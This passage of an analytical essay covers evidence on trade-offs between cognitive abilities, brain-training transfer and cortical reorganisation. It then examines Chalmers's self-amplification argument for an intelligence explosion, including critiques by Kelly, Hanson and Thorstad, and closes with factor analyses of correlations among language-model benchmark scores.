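where T is the variance due to differences in people's total stock, and S is the variance due to how they divide it. If people differ only in how they divide it, the correlation is −1. If T is three times S, it is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, the usual figure for mental tests. We therefore can't rule out trade-offs within people by comparing people with one another.

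Trade-offs between abilities can happen, but they don't seem to accompany every gain. Faloon's span for digits grew elevenfold while his span for letters stayed ordinary. The taxi drivers did as well as other people on most of the tests, so their results don't confirm Tooby's "iron law" that anything that makes us intelligent about one thing makes us stupid about others.

### Learning to read

People invented writing only about 5,000 years ago, too recently for a brain circuit specific to reading to have evolved. Yet in nearly everyone who can read, a small area on the underside of the left hemisphere responds strongly to written words.

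Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned the brains of 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Of these, 31 had learned to read as children, 22 had learned as adults and 10 had never learned. The visual word form area responded more strongly to letters in better readers, and people who had learned as adults showed much the same change as those who had learned as children. The area also responded slightly less to faces in better readers, which suggested that some of it had switched from processing faces to processing words.

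In a study published in 2018, Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz, Karla Monzalvo and Stanislas Dehaene scanned ten children repeatedly during their first year of school and got a different result. A response to words soon appeared in tissue that had responded weakly to pictures of tools, while the response to faces didn't shrink. Ten children are too few to rule out a small loss, but the study gives good reason to doubt that learning to read simply displaces an existing ability.

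Dehaene proposes that reading recycles brain tissue that already had a suitable function, such as recognising small shapes, and suitable connections to language areas. Practice would then explain why the area responds to words, and inheritance why it is in nearly the same place in different people.

### Whether training spreads to other abilities

Faloon's gain may have been narrow because he practised a very narrow task. Many companies and researchers have hoped to produce broader gains by training working memory, which people use in a wide range of tasks. Psychologists call an improvement on tasks unlike the practised ones *far transfer*. It should be large if training raises a general ability, small and gradual if abilities help each other grow, and absent if people only learn tricks for the practised test.

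In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working-memory training. People improved on memory tasks similar to the ones they had practised. But compared with people who had done some other activity, they showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic. This comparison matters because people who know they are receiving brain training may expect to improve, and so try harder on the final tests.

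Some results have been more hopeful. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues pooled 20 studies of the same working-memory exercise and found a gain in reasoning of about 0.24 of a standard deviation, or between three and four IQ points. Schmiedek, Lövdén and Ulman Lindenberger also reported in 2010 that younger adults who practised for about 100 days made a small gain in reasoning. But the comparison group had no training, so expectations may have contributed.

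In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined 14 earlier meta-analyses of training in working memory, music, chess and video games. After they allowed for participants' expectations and journals' tendency to publish positive results, far transfer (improvement on tasks unlike the training) was close to zero. This is strong evidence that a few weeks of training doesn't raise a general ability. It is weaker evidence against the idea that abilities help each other grow, because the predicted effect is small and might take years of childhood to appear.

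School is a much longer and broader form of training, and it does seem to raise IQ. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, including cases where a change in the law had forced some children to stay at school longer. Each extra year of education raised IQ by about one to five points.

Even this might not be a gain in general ability. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten varied tests at about 70. Among people with the same childhood score, those with more education tended to score higher in later life. A model in which education improved several specific skills fitted the data better than one in which it raised the general factor. Long training in many subjects can evidently raise average scores without improving a general ability that underlies them.

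People could use the same learning mechanism for every skill even though far transfer fails, just as AlphaZero used the same algorithm to train separate networks for chess and Go.

### Whether brain areas can take on new work

Injury and the loss of a sense provide evidence about whether a brain area's job is fixed. If the area that normally handles vision could handle language instead, its job would depend on the input it receives. Makin and Krakauer deny that such a switch happens at any age. They accept that practice changes the brain, but distinguish this from *reorganisation*, in which an area gets a new input, performs a new computation on it and thereby supports new behaviour. They argue that no classic study shows all three.

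#### Ferrets that saw with their hearing areas

Researchers redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to a relay that normally passes sound to the auditory cortex, the brain's main hearing area. As the animals grew, patches of their auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as patches of a normal visual cortex do.

A second experiment tested whether the ferrets could use this rewiring. Researchers trained them to respond one way to light and another way to sound. The ferrets still recognised light as light when their normal visual pathway no longer worked. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex as well, the ferrets mostly lost this ability but could still respond to sound.

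Makin and Krakauer call the work seminal but interpret it cautiously. Noticing a light is simpler than judging the angle of a line, so the behaviour didn't depend on the most impressive change in the cortex. They also quote the original researchers' suggestion that the main sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever they receive. The auditory cortex may have been able to process vision because it already worked in much the same way as the visual cortex.

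#### Language after a stroke around birth

Language normally depends more on the left half of the brain than on the right. Some children who have a stroke on the left around the time of birth still develop normal language, and scans show activity in the matching areas on the right. The left temporal lobe usually contains important language areas, but Makin and Krakauer describe one person born without it whose brain processed language entirely on the right.

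But the right side of the brain is already active during language tasks in most people, and damage to it around birth can also impair language. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the right side strengthens an ability it already has. They also note that most children recover poorly from strokes around birth and have lifelong disabilities, which would be surprising if any area of a young brain could take on any function.

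#### The visual cortex of people born blind

When blind people read Braille, listen to speech or do arithmetic, their visual cortex becomes active. In one experiment, disrupting it with magnetic pulses doubled their errors in reading Braille. In *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017), the neuroscientist Marina Bedny argues from such findings that the young cortex can take on a very wide range of functions.

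Makin and Krakauer reply that many of these areas already respond to touch and sound in sighted people, only more weakly. An area that responds to the sight of hands also responds when a blind person feels the shape of a hand, so it seems to do the same job with a different sense. The magnetic pulses disrupted Braille reading more when aimed at the visual cortex than at the brain's touch area. That result is suspicious because the touch area should matter at least as much, and the pulses can affect distant parts of the brain. Children as old as 12 have gained some sight immediately after surgery to remove cataracts they were born with. This should have been much harder if other functions had taken over the visual cortex, although some of these children may have been able to see a little before surgery.

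Practice may explain much of blind people's finer sense of touch. In one study, they began with an advantage over sighted people at telling patterns apart by touch, but after up to four days of training the groups did not differ significantly. Experiments on deaf cats suggest that some other advantages depend on the cortex of the missing sense. Certain deaf cats were better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision, but the advantage disappeared when researchers cooled an auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds. In these cats, the area seems to have still helped to locate things, using sight instead of sound.

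#### Maps that only seem to move

Some apparent changes come from the way researchers draw maps of the brain. Suppose a patch of cortex has a response of 10 to the index finger, 6 to the middle finger and 5 to the ring finger. Researchers who label each patch by the finger it responds to most will label this one "index finger". If the person loses that finger, researchers can no longer test it, so they label the patch "middle finger". The middle finger seems to have taken over the patch, although the patch's response to it is still 6.

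Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment in which researchers numbed one finger and found that its neighbours had apparently taken over its territory on the brain's map of the hand. The researchers then redrew the map from before the injection, leaving that finger out, and got statistically the same result.

Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) report a stronger test in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*. They scanned three adults before an arm amputation and for between six months and five years afterwards. All three could still feel the missing hand and try to move it, and trying to move it produced much the same brain activity as before the amputation. A computer program trained on the earlier scans identified which finger they were trying to move at the last scan, with about 90% accuracy for two of them and 67% for the third. The brain area for the lips did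 not spread into the area for the hand, although the older theory predicted that it would.

Three people are a small sample, and Makin is one of the researchers, but comparing the same brains before and after removes the main weakness of earlier work. The result applies only to adults and to one kind of map, so it can't settle what happens in a child who has never seen.

#### Replies to the critique

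Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept Makin and Krakauer's conditions as a reasonable standard for reorganisation in the strict sense. But they argue that stronger versions of existing responses can't explain all the activity in blind people's visual cortex. Parts of it respond more to complicated sentences than to simple ones, and more to hard sums than to easy ones. Blind people with more activity there also do better on tests of grammar. Language and arithmetic have much less in common with vision than recognising a shape by touch does.

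The age at which a person loses a sense also matters, but its effect varies by ability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroplasticity* states that large-scale changes between the senses occur only in people who lack a sense from birth. Xiao and colleagues report that responses to speech and arithmetic are stronger or more specialised in people born blind than in those who lose their sight as adults. For some other abilities, such as recognising voices, people who lose their sight later can also show specialised responses.

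In *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, Tian and colleagues compared brain activity at rest in 30 blind adults, 50 blindfolded sighted adults and 475 infants. In sighted adults, activity in the visual cortex is more closely linked to areas for hearing, touch and movement than to the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and other complex thought. In blind adults, the link to the prefrontal cortex is the stronger one. The infants' secondary visual areas were more like those of the blind adults, while their primary visual cortex was in between. Sight may therefore change a pattern that blind people keep from infancy. The journal's reviewers noted that other connections in infants look more like those of sighted adults, so this explanation doesn't fit all the results.

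Xiao and colleagues use "functional reorganisation" to mean a change in when an area becomes active and which other areas it works with. They don't claim to have shown that the visual cortex performs an entirely new computation. Reorganisation in this weaker sense clearly happens in blind people. Whether it also happens in Makin and Krakauer's stricter sense is unsettled, and the visual cortex's responses to grammar and arithmetic are the best evidence that it might.

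### One learning mechanism or many inherited circuits

One interpretation is that the brain has a single learning mechanism, whose limited resources go to whatever a person practises. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* presents an extreme version, describing the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as essentially a blank slate at birth. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* presents a milder version, treating the changes in blind people's brains as skill learning. On this view, the scientist's abilities are uneven because he practised some things and neglected others.

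The rival interpretation is that people inherit many specialised circuits that can each change only a little. The scientist might then have had a good circuit for mathematics and a poor one for languages, and no amount of study would have made them equally good.

The evidence counts against the extreme forms of both views, that the brain is a blank slate and that its circuits are fixed. The word area is in nearly the same place in different readers, and an amputee's brain keeps a map of the missing hand for years, which a blank slate wouldn't explain. But fixed circuits wouldn't explain how people learn to read at all, or how ferrets came to see with their auditory cortex. The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* takes the middle position that the brain combines inherited specialized circuits with others that form through plasticity.

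The dispute over reorganisation is also less relevant than it seems to whether the brain has a common learning mechanism. Makin and Krakauer deny that an area can change its job, but they explain changes throughout the brain by the same basic processes, such as the strengthening of connections between cells that are active together. A brain could learn everything by one such rule and still have areas that can't exchange jobs, because their inherited connections give them different things to learn from. In *Anatomical and functional plasticity in early blind individuals*, Bock and Fine (2014) propose a similar idea, comparing the cortex to a "mixture of experts", a computer model whose parts each specialise in certain inputs. But a shared rule for strengthening connections would be far from a theory of reasoning.

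Practice can clearly raise one ability a great deal without raising the rest. We would expect this from narrow practice whether the brain had one learning mechanism or many, so we can't use the scientist's scores or Faloon's to tell which it has. It would help more to know whether the ferrets' rewiring would have worked if the signals from the eyes had gone to the prefrontal cortex, whose structure is quite different from that of the sensory areas. Makin and Krakauer say this is an open question. If a ferret could learn to see with its prefrontal cortex, the case for a general learning mechanism would be much stronger. If it couldn't, the original experiments might show only that hearing and vision use similar machinery.

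## Self-amplifying capacities: what self-improvement needs instead of a single axis

We can decide whether machines could improve themselves without settling how the brain learns. A machine might get better at building machines while its other abilities stayed the same or even declined. Chalmers based an argument on this possibility in 2010, and that argument is the best reply to critics who think self-improvement needs a single axis of intelligence. Those critics have better arguments than the story of the uneven scientist.

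### The case for needing a single axis

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. He says that people who expect superhuman AI imagine intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius further up and machines soon to be louder still. If they were right, we should be able to rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas by intelligence, but nobody can. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond any of us, but it is dim in other ways.

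Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* calls Kelly's essay unconvincing, and this step is certainly too quick. Chen, the invented person with the lowest score on all four tasks, ranks below Ada and Boris whatever weights we choose. A machine that beat every person at every task would be smarter than us in the same way, however many dimensions intelligence has. Kelly doubts that anyone will build one, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. He points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. His doubt is a reasonable prediction about engineering, but it doesn't make the phrase meaningless.

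Kelly also lists possible kinds of mind. One could create a greater mind that creates a greater one still. Another could make only one greater mind, and a third could imagine a greater mind but not make it. He offers them as examples of how varied minds could be, but whether recursive self-improvement will happen depends on which of them we build.

The economist Robin Hanson raises a different problem in *The Betterness Explosion* (Overcoming Bias, 2011). He imagines someone who discovers a grand theory of "betterness". She uses it to improve her health, wealth and work habits, as well as the theory itself, until she can win any election or conquer anyone who opposes her. The story sounds silly because better jokes, better sleep and better weapons seem to have nothing in common except that people want them. Hanson thinks "intelligence" means much the same thing as betterness, but only for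 mental abilities. To make something broadly smarter, we would have to improve many of its capabilities, and few theories help with more than a narrow range.

Hanson allows one exception. If a drug has left someone barely able to think, taking her off it can improve many of her abilities at once. This exception may matter more than he suggests. Her abilities recover together because they all depend on something the drug impaired. Similarly, a better learning algorithm for AlphaZero could improve its chess, shogi and Go together.

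One reader similarly replied at Overcoming Bias that no single mechanism makes both a better cup of tea and a better car, but that there might well be mechanisms behind all intelligent behaviour that engineers could improve. Another thought that designers could manage without a general theory. They could add neurons to a simulated brain, see whether it ran mazes better, and continue by trial and error much faster than evolution does. Hanson doesn't call an intelligence explosion impossible, but he wants clearer signs that a powerful theory of intelligence exists before he takes fears of an explosion seriously. That is fair if the explosion has to improve everything at once.

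Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the narrower, more defensible claim that progress doesn't run along a single line, and they don't object to the idea that it could be fast. A hiker climbing a mountain has to pass the three-quarter mark on any path to the top, but they argue that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark, and so could not grow exponentially. They still expect AI systems that are extremely good at many things and surprisingly bad at others, and such a system could be good at building AI systems.

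### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. (His G is unrelated to Spearman's g.) G is a *self-amplifying capacity*, meaning that an increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. H is any capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science. In Good's original argument, intelligence is both G and H. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a possible G and some specific reasoning ability as a possible H.

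He represents each capacity by a *parameter*, a function that assigns every cognitive system a positive number, higher for systems with more of the capacity. His other definitions build on this.

- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever system a has more G than system b, H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with twice as much G then has at least twice as much H.
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which all systems exceed that level of H. Systems with that much G must also be possible.
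- G′(x) is the highest value of G that system x could give to something it creates.
- G is *self-amplifying* relative to x if G′(x) is greater than G(x), and G strictly tracks G′ among x's successors, the systems that descend from x through a series with ever more G.

The argument itself is short.

1. G is self-amplifying relative to us.
2. G loosely tracks H among our successors.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels.

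A *defeater* is anything that stops systems from using their capacity to create other systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to. Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents an explosion, it will most likely be a lack of motivation or a deliberate effort to stop it. But defeaters don't affect whether the premises are true.

For example, suppose people have a programming ability of 100, and the best AI programmer they can build has 120.

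1. The first AI system has 1.2 times as much G as we have.
2. Since G strictly tracks G′, it also has at least 1.2 times our ability to create programmers. We could create one with 120, so it can create one with at least 1.2 × 120 = 144.
3. That second system has at least 1.2 times as much G as its maker, so it can create one with at least 1.2 × 144, or about 173.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later system, so after n generations G is at least 100 × 1.2ⁿ.
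5. Since 1.2²⁵ is about 95 and 1.2²⁶ is about 114, G passes a hundred times the human level in the 26th generation.
6. Because G loosely tracks H, H will pass any given level once G is high enough.

Kelly objects that nothing physical is infinite, and that the limit of intelligence may be only slightly above our level, or even at it. Chalmers can accept a limit, because his argument only requires G to keep growing for enough generations, 26 in this example. He would find it surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit recently.

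The last step is weaker than it looks, because loose tracking allows H to rise very slowly. If H grows with the square root of G, a hundredfold rise in H requires a 10,000-fold rise in G, which takes 51 generations. If H starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time G is multiplied by ten, reaching 100 takes about 1,250 generations. Both cases satisfy the second premise, but skill at noughts and crosses doesn't, because nobody can do better than perfect play.

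### An explosion with an uneven profile

Imagine a line of AI systems in which each generation is 20% better than the last at programming and 10% better at proving theorems, but 10% worse at reading facial expressions. People score 100 on each of these skills.

| Generation | Programming | Proving theorems | Reading faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 110 | 90 |
| 10 | 619 | 259 | 35 |
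| 26 | 11,448 | 1,192 | 6 |

Whether the 26th system is more intelligent than a person depends on how general intelligence is measured. Its average score is about 42 times ours, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that a measure might give a low total to any system that is bad enough at an important kind of task, however well it does at another. The 26th system is a more extreme version of the brilliant scientist in the critics' story, and it could score below us if reading faces is important. Either way, its programming ability has exploded, and its ability to prove theorems has followed.

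The example assumes that a system can build a better programmer without being able to read faces. If it had to interview people to find out what the next system should do, its weakness at reading faces could hold up the whole process.

### Diminishing returns

The derivation depends most on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in a system's intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in its capacity to design intelligent systems. In the version with G, strict tracking plays the same role. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

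The total gain in that case is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which never exceeds about 1.21. Returns can also diminish more slowly. If the tenth gain is a tenth of the first and the hundredth is a hundredth of it, the total has no ceiling, but it grows so slowly that this makes little practical difference.

| Gain in each generation | G after 10 generations | G after 26 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
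| 20% every time | 6.2 times | 114 times | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 times | 1.46 times | None, but doubling takes more than 600 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | About 1.21 times |

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that returns are likely to diminish. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea, and he notes that Chalmers may not need it. His doubts are about growth, so they apply to programming ability as much as to intelligence.

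An intelligence explosion requires growth that is both fast and sustained. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Thorstad warns that fast growth often levels off. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to flatten at about 11 billion.

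Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept doubling its chips' capacity about every two years, but its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Physical limits are getting closer, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

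Chalmers's evidence on the other side is thin. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems to have made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad makes several objections to this example:

- It comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that high returns will last.
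- Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer.
- The difference in design ability may not have been small.
- Turing's machines may not have been able to design anything.

The last objection is the most damaging, because a capacity is self-amplifying only if the thing created has more of it. If a brilliant designer builds a machine that can't design anything, the series ends with that machine.

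Thorstad's argument from research productivity is less persuasive. Chips kept improving exponentially despite the eighteenfold fall, because the industry put far more people and money into research. In a self-improving process, the better systems would provide some of that extra effort themselves. Thorstad replies that the difficulty lies in the problem, so new researchers can't get rid of it. That's true, but better researchers can solve hard problems faster, so the outcome depends on whether their ability grows faster than the difficulty.

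Suppose people take 12 months to build the first system, with a 20% gain in G, and each system then works at a speed proportional to its G. Suppose also that each further 20% gain takes more work than the last. This table shows how much the outcome depends on the size of that increase in work.

| Extra work for each new gain | Time taken by the second gain | Time to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
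| 10% | 11 months | About 11 years |
| 20% | 12 months | 26 years |
| 30% | 13 months | About 84 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress speeds up in the top row and slows down in the bottom one. Yudkowsky's *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement we get by using better algorithms and faster computers to design minds. Thorstad's figures for drugs and chips are good evidence that the work gets harder, but they can't show which row describes AI, because they come from fields where the researchers didn't become steadily more capable.

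Evidence from AI would be more useful, but it is hard to interpret. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, which is what we might expect in the top row. But more staff or computing power could produce the same acceleration without any help from the models.

Chalmers's formal derivation also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If the first took a year and each later one took twice as long as the one before, 26 generations would take about 67 million years. He expects better hardware to make the later steps faster, and he suggests that a limited gain in intelligence with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. He may be right, but faster thinking helps less when a project has to wait for something other than thinking.

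### What counts as proportionate

Chalmers admits that if his argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. This is a serious difficulty because whether returns diminish can depend on the scale. For example, if each new AI programmer makes half as many mistakes as the last, the gains shrink when measured by the number of mistakes eliminated but stay constant on a logarithmic scale.

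| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks completed correctly | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.75% |
| Tasks per mistake | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

By the first measure, the gains are about 5.6%, 2.6% and 1.3%, and no system can score above 100%. By the second, ability doubles in every generation. Both rows describe the same programs, so someone who wants to know whether returns are diminishing has to decide which measure matters.

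The same difficulty affects some of Thorstad's evidence. He cites research which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But the gains in chess and Go were measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving its odds exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a measure that rises exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess are such a measure.

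He could fairly reply that better odds at chess don't mean a greater ability to design AI. Quantities that grow exponentially are easy to find, but it is much harder to find one whose growth matters in the right way. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Chalmers deals with this by considering only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough for "a hundred times human level" to count as superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that our intuitions don't correspond to a single scale. Programming is easier to measure meaningfully. We could ask how many hours a skilled person would need to do what a system does in one hour, and it would be clear what a doubling of that number meant. But a system could do ten times as much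 routine work without having any new ideas about how to build its successor. To test the proportionality thesis, we would need to compare the successors that different systems can produce.

### Whether other abilities follow

Even if programming ability did explode, each system could be better than its predecessors at writing programs that write even better programs, and no better at anything else. Chalmers therefore needs his second premise to supply the *correlation condition*, the requirement that the abilities people care about rise along with the self-amplifying one. He acknowledges that greater programming ability might not bring greater ability to solve scientific or social problems, to wage war or to make peace.

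Chalmers points out that the correlations between people's mental abilities may not hold in artificial systems, so they don't settle the matter. Correlations among the abilities of AI systems, which researchers have begun to measure, are more relevant. But they compare existing systems, while the second premise is about what happens as one ability grows from one generation to the next. Programming and medical knowledge might correlate across current systems only because companies with more computing power build systems that are better at both. A system that improved only its programming ability might then gain no medical knowledge.

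Chalmers weakens the condition in two ways. First, the abilities need to rise together only in some type of system that we can build, so designers could choose an architecture where they do. Second, G can correlate with H′, the capacity to create systems that have H, instead of with H itself. For example, a great designer of minds might be able to create happy minds without being happy.

This second change most weakens the argument from uneven scientists, because a builder's weaknesses matter only if they interfere with the building. AlphaZero's designers didn't have to play superhuman Go to build a program that could. Similarly, a physicist who is hopeless at French might help to write an excellent translation program.

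AlphaZero's designers could easily recognise success because the rules of Go determine which player has won. A system trying to create a wise adviser would have to tell wise advice from foolish advice, and it might be unable to do so for the same reason that it isn't wise itself. A reader at Overcoming Bias argued that no system can judge whether a design more intelligent than itself is an improvement. This is too strong, because a weak chess player can see who has been checkmated, but it is a real problem for abilities that are hard to test.

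Chalmers also allows for G and H to amplify each other. Suppose building better AI takes both programming skill and scientific judgement, and neither would keep growing without the other. The argument still works if systems with plenty of both can create systems with significantly more of each. A bundle of different abilities could then improve itself, so critics can't rule out self-improvement just by saying that intelligence is a bundle.

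None of this shows that the abilities we care about will improve along with a self-amplifying capacity. Chalmers only suspects that enough of them will to make an explosion interesting, and he calls the extent of the correlation a substantive open question.

### Whether the argument still needs a definition

Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, complains that Chalmers doesn't address what it would mean for intelligence to explode. This is a fair complaint against anyone who shows that programming ability will grow without limit and then concludes that superintelligence will follow. Without a definition of intelligence, the argument covers only the abilities that someone has named, and each needs its own evidence.

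For many purposes, a list of abilities would be enough, without a single measure of intelligence. If machines far surpassed us at science and at designing weapons, the consequences would be enormous whether or not people agreed on a definition of intelligence. Even if Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that intelligence has no single scale, machines could still improve themselves.

Self-improvement of this kind therefore doesn't need a single axis, but it does depend on two empirical claims. The first is that systems better at building AI will keep producing proportionately better builders for many generations, measured on a scale where proportions are meaningful. The second is that other important abilities will improve as a result. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten draws a similar distinction, agreeing that philosophical disputes about the nature of intelligence are a bad reason to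 deny that AI could become more intelligent, but adding that the possibility of an increase doesn't amount to an explosion.

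## Ability profiles of AI systems

Chalmers warned that the correlations between people's abilities might not hold in artificial systems. Researchers can now check this because they have run thousands of AI systems on the same *benchmarks*, standard tests that a computer can usually mark. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions or write code. Their scores on different benchmarks correlate even more strongly than people's scores on different tests, though partly for reasons that don't apply to people.

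### One factor across many benchmarks

Ilić and Gignac downloaded the results of 3,862 language models in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They compared scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

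They had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, as in Carroll's layered model. That model gave negative variances, which are impossible, so they used one narrower factor that covered knowledge and reading. Their choice of tests probably strengthened the general factor, because nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and none tested spatial ability. AI tests also tend to be much longer than human ones, so luck affects the scores less, which raises the correlations between tests. But even the six shortest tests correlated at 0.63 on average.

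Newer systems and harder tests give a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings below show how strongly seven of the benchmarks reflect that factor.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
|---|---|---|
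| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.922 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 0.834 |
| τ-Bench | Conversations that require the use of tools | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many academic fields | 0.768 |

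Multiplying the loadings of GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench gives a correlation of about 0.87 between their scores, so a model that is good at science questions is nearly always good at programming. Humanity's Last Exam depends on the factor least. Its squared loading is 0.59, so the factor doesn't explain about 41% of the variation in its scores.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 copy of the same leaderboard. Only 96 entries had scores on all 12 chosen benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the usual statistical check supported only one factor. The four work and tool-use benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

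Zhu then tested whether a model's profile contains useful information beyond a single number. He withheld each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Using three factors instead of one reduced the average squared error by 0.037, with scores scaled to a variance of 1. When he used prediction methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted better than three. The profile therefore seems to add some information to a model's general level, but not much on these tests.

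### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

Krakauer examined how the factor changed over time, using published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 22 had scores on all four of his main benchmarks: MMLU, two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and a programming test (HumanEval). He divided the models by release date.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
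|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began when companies introduced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through many steps before answering. Krakauer's explanation is that companies had all taken the same approach, building larger networks and training them on more text, and then began to specialise. He suggests that a second dimension was emerging, separating models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall many facts.

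Four models are far too few to establish this. If two tests correlate at 0.43 across four models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor with so little data, and he found no significant second factor in any of the larger groups he tested. His text is also inconsistent about how many benchmarks he compared. In one place it gives 28 correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs, and 28 pairs would require eight benchmarks.

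The decline also started before reasoning models arrived, and the tests may explain some of it. Krakauer estimates that the best scores on MMLU level off at about 94%. Once most new models score close to the maximum, the correlations can fall even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before. Easy tests can make g look weaker among able people in the same way.

Krakauer argues that gains in one ability come at the expense of others. When he removed the general factor from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But we should expect almost exactly this result even without trade-offs. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's remainders then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has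 to be below it on another. With five tests that vary equally, the remainders correlate at −1/4 on average.

### Why the scores rise together

The most obvious reason for the correlations is progress over time. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show correlations even between unrelated skills. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. If nothing else connected the two tests, release date would still make them correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58.

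Progress over time explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks, because models released at the same time still tend to be good or bad at the same things. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance on five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, but every correlation remained positive. Zhu made a similar adjustment, which lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%.

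Another reason is size, usually measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Ilić and Gignac found that parameter count correlated at 0.54 with a model's general factor score, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for size. Across 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level psychologists find in people.

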